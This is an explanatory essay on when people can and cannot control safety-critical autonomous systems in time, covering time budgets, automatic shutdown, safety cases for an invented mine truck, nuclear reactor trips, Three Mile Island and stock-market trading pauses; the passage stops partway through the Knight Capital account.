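# Human control of safety-critical autonomous systems when no one can intervene in time

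## What human control of a machine requires, and when it is not possible

Many laws, technical standards and codes of ethics require that a person be able to control an autonomous system, meaning a machine that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for instructions. The requirement matters most where a mistake could kill or seriously injure someone, as with driverless cars, reactors, crewless ships and weapons. It is often easy to meet, but a person cannot usefully intervene when a machine acts within a fraction of a second, works where no signal could reach it in time, or acts on more data than a person could read in a week.

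A regulator then has to choose among three options. It can ban the machine and lose whatever the machine does better than people. An automatic emergency brake, for example, is worth having because it does not wait for the driver. The regulator can instead let a company put someone in front of a screen and treat the rule as met. Or it can accept a different safeguard, such as automatic shutdown, and demand evidence that it works.

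The easiest of these courses is to meet the rule only on paper, which has been called "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying what the human does. They draw on Ben Green's 2022 critique of government policies on algorithms. Green found no empirical evidence that a mandatory human reviewer improves decisions, and warned that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm. A collision, unlike some wrong decisions about benefit payments, cannot be reversed.

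### Control, oversight and override

A person has *operational control* of a system if they can change or stop what it does while it is running. An *override* is a human action that replaces or cancels the system's action, as when a driver steers against a lane-keeping system.

*Human oversight* is the wider term in law. It covers monitoring a system, judging its outputs and intervening if needed, but writers disagree about how much intervention it includes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) requires both monitoring and intervention, but counts retraining a system weeks later as an intervention. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a narrower view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on the period when a person can still act before an output takes effect, so its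 use of the term includes operational control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which prevents failures, from oversight, which mostly detects them, repairs the damage or gives managers a reason to do better. On the broadest reading, a company has some oversight of a machine that nobody can stop if it audits the machine's logs once a month.

The "loop" vocabulary causes similar trouble. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the terms by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no result, the person is *in the loop*, as when a car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change. If the system goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed the result, the person is *on the loop*, as when a car picks its own route unless the driver objects. *Out of the loop* usually means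 that nobody can approve or stop the particular action.

The labels matter to a regulator because a rule that treats advance settings and live intervention as the same thing will classify almost every system as under human control. Baum and Laux accept that emergency braking, for example, happens too fast for anyone to correct. Yet if a person can adjust the braking system's sensitivity beforehand, and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves, they count that person as on the loop in an "anticipatory" way. Choosing the setting is a real human decision, and may be the most important one anybody makes about the car, but it is not operational control because it gives nobody a way to help a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

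A person in the loop, who must approve every action, does not necessarily provide more protection than a person on the loop, who supervises and can interrupt. Someone who clicks "approve" without looking contributes less than a prepared supervisor.

### What a person needs in order to intervene

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid writes that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Together, the two accounts give five practical requirements: time, independent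 knowledge, practised skill, a working means of intervention, and the authority to use it. A stop button provides at most the means of intervention.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button. Even when a button works, the operator may not manage to press it if the option to cancel an action lasts only a split second.

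A lack of knowledge is harder to notice. McDermid argues that the person needs a source of information separate from the machine. A judge who receives a computer's sentencing recommendation can compare it with case law and the facts of the case. An operator whose only view of the danger comes from the machine's own display has nothing to compare it with, and will tend to click "OK" on whatever the machine proposes. Skill also fades with disuse, so a driver who rarely drives may know what to do and still do it badly.

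An operator's authority to override a machine depends on the employer. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result. According to the EDPS, however, advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm. Nobody's life depended on an adviser's reaction time in these administrative cases, but a control-room operator who expects punishment for halting production is in much the same position.

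Even a person who has all five can fail to use them because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and not look for evidence against it. As Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational to attend to something else when a system is nearly always right, and a long run without accidents encourages what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for the bias, and making a machine more reliable may make people worse at supervising it. Time pressure can also make the bias worse, and experiments have found it even in experienced professionals.

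Human control is *infeasible* when a person lacks the time, knowledge, skill or means to intervene usefully, even if a stop button exists. A regulator should ask whether someone could fix the problem before calling control infeasible. A rule that requires human control gives a company a reason to fix what it can, such as by repairing a button, training an operator or telling its managers to stop punishing overrides, but the company cannot give a person more time than the hazard allows.

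### The time budget

Whether there is enough time is partly a matter of arithmetic. The time available, from the first sign of danger to the harm, must exceed the sum of the times needed to notice the sign, understand it, decide, act, and let the action take effect:

$$T_{\text{available}} > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} + T_{\text{effect}}$$

A car travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, reaches an obstacle 40 metres ahead in 2.4 seconds. Under hard braking, at a deceleration of 7 m/s², it needs $v^2/2a$, or about 20 metres, to stop. The person must therefore start braking within the first 20 metres, which the car covers in 1.2 seconds. In that time they must notice the obstacle, understand the situation, decide to brake and move a foot to the pedal. An attentive driver might manage this, but someone who first has to look up from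 a book is much less likely to.

The margin shrinks quickly with speed. For a distance $d$, the time left before braking must begin is

$$t = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 80 km/h, the time left to start braking is 0.2 seconds, which is too short for any driver to react. At about 85 km/h, no time is left, so even a computer that reacted instantly could not stop the car in time. Only a lower speed beforehand would have helped.

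A ship travelling at 12 knots will reach a hazard 2 nautical miles ahead in 10 minutes. If the ship needs four minutes to turn clear, an officer has six minutes to check the radar, work out what the other vessels are doing and give an order. That is probably enough for an officer who has been following the traffic.

Nuclear regulators have worked with such time budgets for decades. In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified the need for a time criterion for operators' safety actions. According to the NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, part of the task was to determine whether to require automatic actuation instead. The NRC's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, gives a more detailed method to staff who assess plans to operate equipment by hand during a fire. Timing starts when the operator receives a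 cue. "Diagnosis time" covers examining the data and deciding to act. "Implementation time" covers fetching tools, walking to the right place, doing the work and checking that it had the desired effect.

The guide also separates a *feasible* action from a *reliable* one. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible. To show that it is reliable, different crews must succeed repeatedly and at a high rate, under somewhat varying conditions. A reliable action needs spare time, because a rehearsal leaves out much of what happens in a fire, such as locked doors, a stiff handwheel, smoke, and people getting in each other's way. If the crew has several hours and the job is simple, a short analysis is enough. If it has tens of minutes at most and the job is complicated, the guide calls for far more rigorous analysis, and its pass-or-fail criteria may not be enough to judge the action.

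The guide covers only reactor fires, but its distinction between feasibility and reliability applies equally to cars. A regulator who relies on drivers to prevent deaths needs evidence that they will reliably brake in time, and a demonstration in which an alert test driver does so once shows only that it is feasible.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The arithmetic assumes that the person is ready to act. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation itself makes this unlikely. She observed that designers who want to remove the unreliable human operator still leave that operator the tasks they cannot automate, which in practice are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

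Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

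Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, and it is then unclear why that judgement should prevail.

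Taking over requires skill and a current picture of the process. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost that skill, and operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up a picture of the process. By that measure, the ship's ten minutes may be too few for an officer who begins with no idea of the traffic.

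Bainbridge's short paper argues from other people's studies of process plants and flight decks, and it does not show that every operator fails. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors. Her argument is strongest where failures are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends it to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. These agents produce plans and actions faster than the user can review them, and their constant requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue". The paper's evidence for a lasting loss of skill is still early and rests partly on users' own reports, but the problem of speed does not depend on that evidence.

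Bainbridge's advice varied with the speed of the failure and the cost of stopping. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, frequent simulator practice can help the operator respond in time, and engineers can automate some of the steps and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For these fastest failures, the regulator is left with two of its three choices, the substitute safeguard and the ban.

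### Evidence that a safeguard works

A substitute for human intervention should be trusted only as far as the evidence supports it. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system or a human safeguard will do what its makers claim. A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on that evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, for which engineers designed the system. Automatic flight guidance, for instance, has specified limits of altitude, speed and weather.

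Manheim and Homewood argue that pointing to a human in the loop does not show that anyone meaningfully supervises the system. They say the developer must explain which risks the person addresses and how the arrangement could fail. McDermid adds that the more an operator relies on the system itself for information, the more assurance the system needs.

Such an argument can also go out of date without any change to the machine. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions, on the assumption that someone will be there to notice. If the owner starts using it for deliveries with nobody inside, that assumption fails, and the company has to make its case again.

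## The York proposal: other forms of control when no one can intervene

Under Bainbridge's advice for the fastest failures, a machine protects people by itself, but the law often still requires human control. In 2019 John McDermid, then director of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, offered a way to reconcile the two. He claimed that human control of an autonomous system is always possible, and that the real questions are what form it can take and how to be sure it works. People can control a system while it runs by overriding it. If they lack the time, knowledge or skill to do that, they can still control it beforehand by deciding whether to let it run.

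The information they need before deciding depends on what happens when the system stops. Some machines can stop without causing harm, but others have to keep running for a while, even with a fault, because stopping at once would be dangerous.

### From override to automatic fallback

When operators can override a system, the company must show that they would have what they need to intervene and that they would do so. If the operators get all their information from the system itself, McDermid would ask for about as much assurance as for a system that shuts itself down.

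Where nobody could step in but stopping does no harm, engineers can install an *automated off switch*, a mechanism that detects unacceptable behaviour or conditions and shuts the system down without a person. McDermid's example is a computerised stock market that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The company must show that the switch will detect trouble reliably wherever the system is used, that it will act before the harm occurs, and that the shutdown is itself safe. The time budget for a human operator shrinks to

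$$T_{\text{available}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{stop}}$$

Engineers must still do the understanding and deciding, but before the system starts. They have to define unacceptable behaviour in terms a sensor can measure, which is easy when the limit is a share price but much harder for dangerous driving.

If stopping at once would be dangerous, the system has to keep operating until it reaches a *minimum risk state*, the safest state it can reach when it cannot go on normally. McDermid estimates that a car needs a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over. A ship might need several days to reach port, or might hold its position until a rescue crew arrives. He considers this the hardest case to prove, because the company must show that the system will keep working safely after a failure, including a failure of the AI.

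A rough calculation shows how much the length of the journey matters. If further failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one during a fallback lasting time $T$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If a car and a ship each suffer a serious failure once in 1,000 hours on average, a car that needs 30 seconds to pull over has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of another failure on the way. A ship that needs three days to reach port has about a 1 in 14 chance. The formula also assumes that the first failure does not make another more likely, which is optimistic if, say, a flooded engine room caused the first failure.

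The burden of proof grows because designers have to foresee more. A capable operator can make up for some of what they missed. With an automated off switch, designers must work out in advance how the system will recognise trouble, but the response is always the same. For a fallback to a minimum risk state, they must also work out how the system can carry on safely from wherever the trouble starts. Some naval engineers already tighten their demands for evidence as people move from in the loop to on the loop and beyond, according to UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), a conference abstract.

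### A safety case for a mine truck

McDermid later helped write York's detailed guidance on how to argue that an autonomous system is safe, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). York first issued it in 2022, and the current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026 and mainly revises the advice on testing and proof. SACE starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It then divides this into the claims that the system is safe inside its operational design domain (SACE calls its version the "operational domain model") and that it remains safe if it ends up outside.

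A companion method, AMLAS, covers components that learn from data, such as software that detects people in camera images. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Engineers define the component's role in the whole system, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, and check that the training data are suitable. They then check the training itself, test the trained model on data it has not seen, and check it again after it is built into the system. The method starts with the whole system because the danger of an error depends on how the system uses the component's output. For example, confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign is dangerous in a car that sets its speed by the signs it detects, but harmless in an app that only counts them.

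Here is how the two methods might apply to an invented driverless truck that carries ore along a fenced road in an open-cast mine. It travels at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, and with a full load on dry gravel it brakes at 2 m/s². If a worker steps out 40 metres ahead, the formula for the car in the previous section gives

$$t = \frac{40}{10} - \frac{10}{2 \times 2} = 1.5 \text{ seconds}$$

in which to start braking. One supervisor in a control room watches twenty trucks, so human control is infeasible. The truck's computer reacts in half a second and stops the truck in 30 metres. On the level road, stopping is harmless as long as the trucks behind keep their distance. On the steep ramp out of the pit, a stopped truck could roll back, so a truck with a fault must continue to a parking bay at the top.

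The company's main claim is that the truck is sufficiently safe to carry ore on this road, by day and night, in light rain and moderate dust. It has agreed with the mine inspector that "sufficiently safe" means fewer than one collision with a person or an occupied vehicle per million operating hours. Four sub-claims support the main claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
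| On the road, the truck stops before it hits a person or vehicle. | Tests of the detector on images from this mine, in all permitted conditions; braking trials with a full load on wet and dry gravel | A worker may be crouching, half hidden by a bank, or dressed unlike anyone in the images. |
| The truck detects when conditions exceed its limits. | Trials in which it approaches and crosses each limit, in both directions | Its sensor measures the dust around the truck, and the dust ahead may be thicker. |
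| If the main computer or a sensor fails on the level road, a separate off switch applies the brakes within half a second. | Trials in which engineers disconnect each part of a moving truck in turn and time the response | A single cause, such as a power fault, could disable the computer and the switch together. |
| If the same failure happens on the ramp, a backup computer brings the truck to the parking bay. | Simulations of every single failure at points all along the ramp; trials with sensors disabled | Two parts may fail at once, or the real gravel may be looser than the simulated gravel. |

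The main claim follows only if these sub-claims cover every serious hazard, so Hawkins and colleagues also ask for an argument that the list of hazards is complete enough. They accept that nobody can list everything that might happen in a complicated place such as a city street. Listing the hazards is much easier for a fenced road with one kind of traffic, which is a good reason to begin with mines.

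The company cannot practically replace the argument with a driving record, because showing with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below one per million hours would take about three million hours without a collision. Twenty trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would need 25 years to reach that total. The company therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence, and Hawkins and colleagues describe the weakness of each. Tests on the real machine cover only a sample of situations. Simulation can cover rare and dangerous ones, but someone has to show that it resembles the mine. A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a model of the truck, but the model may leave out something that matters, so Hawkins and colleagues advise using proof together with testing.

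The last column of the table is the most useful to the inspector. Suppose that nearly all the workers in the training images wore reflective jackets. The detector can detect a worker in a jacket at 60 metres, but the inspector asks for trials without jackets, and these show a range of only 25 metres. The truck needs 30 metres to stop, so the first sub-claim is false. The company can retrain the detector or slow the truck down. At 8 metres per second, the truck stops in 20 metres on dry gravel. On wet gravel, it brakes half as hard, so the limit would have to be about 6 metres per second for it to stop in 21 metres.

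SACE allows for such limits, which it calls a "reduced operating domain". In one of its examples, a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed to a safe place, using only its short-range sensors.

The doubt about dust is harder to remove, because the truck's instruments measure its surroundings imperfectly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that uses fast windscreen wiping as a sign that the rain has become too heavy for automated driving. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. The mine could likewise set the truck's dust limit well below the level at which the detector starts to miss people. The mine would then lose some production, because the truck would stop more often than necessary.

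Handing over to the supervisor is not a safe answer to every doubt in the table. SACE permits a handover to a person, but warns that the person may need far more time than it takes to react. It cites experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steady a car's steering after taking over. The truck travels 350 metres in that time. SACE also warns that a supervisor who misunderstands what the machine is doing may override a safe action and make matters worse.

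### Whether a decision to deploy is control

Someone could accept all this engineering and still object to calling it "control". A person who lights a firework decides to launch it, but nobody would say they control it in flight. Similarly, the inspector who approved the truck last year cannot stop it when it is about to hit a worker.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give McDermid some support in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, an influential philosophical account of the control people need to remain morally responsible for what a machine does. They argue that being in the loop is not enough. They adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and propose two necessary conditions, neither of which requires anyone to be able to intervene at the last moment.

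The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but was really detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A truck that stops for reflective jackets has the same defect. It may stop for every person while everyone wears a jacket, but it does not track the reason for stopping, which is that a person is in the way.

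The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one designer or operator who properly understands the system and their own moral responsibility for its effects. That person need not be able to act when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots should check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If they could have checked and did not, they may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent.

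On this account, a decision to deploy can be part of meaningful human control but is not enough alone. The inspector's signature does not make the truck track the right reasons, and if neither the inspector nor anyone at the company understands the detector, the tracing condition also fails. The account also sets a lower standard than the word "control" suggests. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and the authors accept that a system under meaningful human control could still pursue bad goals. A truck could satisfy both conditions while following a company's considered decision to put output ahead of safety.

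Manheim and Homewood would classify the same arrangements differently. They count an operational measure as control if it works before or during use, so a speed limit in the truck's software and an automatic brake both qualify. They exclude governance decisions, and treat audits and reviews before deployment as oversight. The truck's off switch would therefore be control, and the inspector's approval would be oversight, which they say can prevent harm only through some control. They also doubt that fixed limits alone are enough unless engineers can specify every relevant situation. Engineers do this routinely for a car's fuel injectors, which work too fast for anyone to supervise, but they cannot do it for a machine with an open-ended task.

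The disagreement is partly about words, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are mainly interested in who is responsible, and Manheim and Homewood in what prevents the failure. For a safety regulator, preventing the failure comes first, so Manheim and Homewood's distinction is more useful. It prevents a company from presenting an approval certificate as if it were a safeguard. The power to approve is still valuable, because an inspector can use it to keep a dangerous truck out of the mine, and an inspector who can also withdraw approval can keep the whole fleet parked the next day. But this is not operational control, and a law that requires someone to be able to intervene should not treat it as such. If legislators are willing to accept an automated off switch or a fallback instead, they should say so in the law and specify the evidence they want.

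*Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter on autonomous weapons, tries to avoid the problem by suggesting "command" instead of "control". People exercise command through directives they write before deployment. The word is more accurate for orders given in advance, but it could be just as falsely reassuring if nobody checks that the machine can follow the orders.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) address the worry about false reassurance in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They propose that the person responsible for an AI agent should set its rules and limits in advance, specify when it must hand a matter back, and later inspect what it did and revise the rules. They concede that the resulting documents could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. They reply that the rules must state the reasons behind them, and that people must compare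 the agent's whole course of action with those reasons. This makes it possible to recognise an illusion of control, they say, though it does not rule one out.

They also argue that whoever sets the rules must answer for any harm within their role, even harm they could not have foreseen on the day, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering for harm means owing an explanation, which may be a good one, and does not imply blame. Under this argument, a manager at the mine could not simply say that the truck acted by itself. This gives companies a reason to take precautions, but it does not protect a worker on the road if a company fails to take them.

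### Who judges the case, and how long it stays true

McDermid's proposal moves the human decision from an operator to whoever approves the safety case, often a regulator. He acknowledges that regulators will need the knowledge and skills to do this. Many may not have them. An inspector whose only information is several hundred pages from the company is in much the same position as an operator who sees only the machine's own display, although the inspector has months to think instead of seconds.

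The guidance leaves some of the hardest judgements to others. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. They report that when the UK's Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver, none of the three options won a majority. They also say that the lack of accepted standards for testing autonomous systems makes it harder to judge whether a company has tested enough. They point out that the people who decide that a risk is acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. For example, the engineers who design a car make that judgement for its passengers and for everyone else on the road.

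Defenders of safety cases can reply that they have long been in use. Paterson and colleagues note that rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require them. A safety case also makes the company state its assumptions, so an outsider can challenge them one at a time, as the inspector did with the jackets. But this works only if the inspector has the expertise to challenge them and the right to ask for new trials. A regulator that cannot follow the argument should refuse permission or pay for an independent expert who can. When nobody can intervene later, this review may be the last chance for someone outside the company to prevent an accident, and that chance is wasted if the person who approves the case does not understand it.

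An approval can also become out of date. McDermid notes that an automated off switch is harder to assure when the system can learn while it operates, because the switch may have to catch behaviour that did not exist during the tests. SACE covers only engineers' work before deployment, although that work should take later operation and maintenance into account. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before use, and is not mainly about generative AI. York has since extended both methods. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance* includes a wider framework, the "BIG Argument", which combines York's methods and covers the most advanced models (frontier AI).

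The simplest remedy is to forbid learning during operation. The company freezes the truck's software on the day of approval and submits any update with new evidence before installing it. The truck therefore cannot adapt to a new hazard until engineers have retrained it and the inspector has reviewed the results. Engineers can also keep the off switch separate from the parts that learn, so that updating the detector does not change the switch they tested.

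The mine can still change after the software is frozen, however. The company may widen the road, buy a different make of pickup or start a night shift with contractors who wear different clothes. In the University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022), Simon Smith, chief architect at the technology company CACI, describes a move from trying to test everything in advance to continually assessing evidence and risk. For the truck, that would mean recording every emergency stop and near miss, comparing them with what the safety case predicted, and parking the fleet if they differ too much. The inspector can make all of this a condition of approval, including the number of near misses at which the trucks must stop.

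## Automatic shutdown in nuclear reactors and stock markets

Nuclear plants and stock exchanges have relied on automatic off switches for decades. Under the rules for both, a machine is supposed to act first and people second. Accidents in these fields show what happens when people interfere with the switch, when a company never builds one, and when hundreds of switches operate at once.

### How a reactor shuts itself down

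A reactor has a control system, which keeps power and temperature steady, and a separate protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the most common type, four sets of sensors measure quantities such as the pressure and temperature of the cooling water and the number of neutrons leaving the core. Each set has its own electronics and power supply. If any two of the four sets detect that a quantity has crossed its limit, the system cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods, which absorb neutrons, fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Engineers call this a *trip*. A loss of power to the magnets also trips the reactor.

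The two-out-of-four vote protects against opposite errors. One faulty sensor cannot shut the plant down for no reason, and one dead sensor cannot keep it running. Suppose each set has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real fault. The reactor fails to trip only if at least three sets miss it, and if they fail independently the chance of that is about

$$4 \times 0.01^3 = 0.000004$$

or 4 in a million.

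A trip stops the chain reaction but does not by itself make the reactor safe. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power, or some 200 megawatts in a large reactor. Pumps must remove that heat for days. In McDermid's terms, the chain reaction has an off switch, but the plant as a whole must still reach a minimum risk state.

### The 30-minute principle

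The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to expect safety systems to start automatically "for all fast acting faults (typically less than 30 minutes)" and then to work without human intervention (*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, 2014). Staff should also be able to start a safety system themselves, but the design should ensure that they "cannot negate a correct safety system action". These principles guide inspectors' judgement and are mostly not law. The operator of an older plant may rely on human action in less than 30 minutes, but has to show why automating it is not reasonably practicable.

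According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the half hour rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. It does not come from a study of how long operators need. It also requires designers to provide equipment with enough capacity to last until someone has had time to think.

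Suppose an automatic system cools a reactor from a tank that lasts 50 minutes, and operators then have to connect a second supply, which takes 15 minutes. In the simulator, they work out what to do in 12 minutes. The company must still assume that they start 30 minutes after the first indication in the control room, so they finish after 45 minutes, 5 minutes before the tank is empty. If they needed 35 minutes to work out what to do, they would finish just as the tank ran dry, and the company would need a bigger tank.

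ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver may get credit for reacting sooner, because the driver is already paying attention, can see what has gone wrong, and always has the same safe response, which is to stop.

The wording may soon change. In ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the principle still requires automatic action for fast faults, but the 30-minute period moves to the supporting text, starts at the fault itself, and applies "unless appropriately justified". According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), comments closed in September and the final version is due in December 2026. Until then, the 2014 edition, which ONR last revised in 2020, remains in use.

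### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why a regulator might stop operators from cancelling a safety action. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds, but a relief valve on the cooling circuit stuck open and let coolant escape. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost water.

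Steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit and pushing water into the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising and, because they had been trained to avoid overfilling it, concluded that the circuit had too much water. Less than five minutes after the accident began, they turned off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. The core later overheated, and about half of it melted. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

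A light on the control panel had also misled them. It went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. Under ONR's principles, designers should guard against this kind of mistake by measuring what the plant is doing, for instance by measuring the flow of coolant rather than inferring it from the power supplied to a pump.

No automatic system isolated the stuck valve during the accident. A supervisor who arrived about two hours later suspected a leak and had the operators close a second valve behind it, so the accident does not support keeping people out altogether. The supervisor came to the problem fresh, which fits the reasoning behind the half hour.

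The rule against cancelling a "correct" action requires some way to decide what is correct, because the operators at Three Mile Island thought the emergency pumps were making things worse. ONR's guide uses the protection signal to decide. While the signal continues and the safety system is working, operators should not be able to turn the system off or reduce its action. If the system fails to work properly, they may step in immediately. Operators therefore have to accept an unnecessary shutdown when the signal is false. The rule is sensible only where a false shutdown does little harm, and ONR asks for independent channels and majority voting to make false shutdowns rare.

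### What nuclear regulators say about AI

The protection systems above follow fixed rules. In *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) contrast this kind of automation with autonomy, the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance. They sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. The most difficult group includes AI-optimised protection algorithms, whose output people may not be able to check in a reasonable time. For this group, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures.

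The regulators generally advise using the simplest suitable technology. In many cases this could mean pairing the AI with a simple conventional system that prevents its unknown failures from causing harm. Where the consequences are gravest, they expect AI to be "very challenging to justify", at least until better verification methods exist. They are less concerned about an AI system that handles material inside a sealed glove box, because the radiation dose it spares workers may far outweigh the small risk of damage to the box. The paper is not formal guidance, and each regulator would still assess a proposal for itself.

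More recent work is encouraging about AI in general but cautious about safety functions. After a trial project with industry, ONR (2026) reported in May that companies could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under the existing rules. It plans to share lessons from the project, including how to provide assurance for AI and how AI fits into existing safety cases. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an international project on monitoring reactors with AI concluded that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough where the safety consequences are higher.

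Under ONR's principles, people should be able to change a protection system's logic or trip levels only through secure, strictly controlled maintenance, so the system could hardly keep learning during operation.

### Price bands and trading pauses

Stock markets have a similar problem, though events move faster and money is at stake instead of lives. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. When the fall was at its worst, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

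US exchanges now apply *price bands* to individual shares. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule generally pauses the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading ends for the day.

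### Knight Capital

Price bands limit how far a price can jump, but a firm's own software can still ruin the firm. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the causes.

Knight had installed new software for sending orders to the market, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code. When the market opened, a setting meant for the new software activated the old code, which sent orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders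 into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

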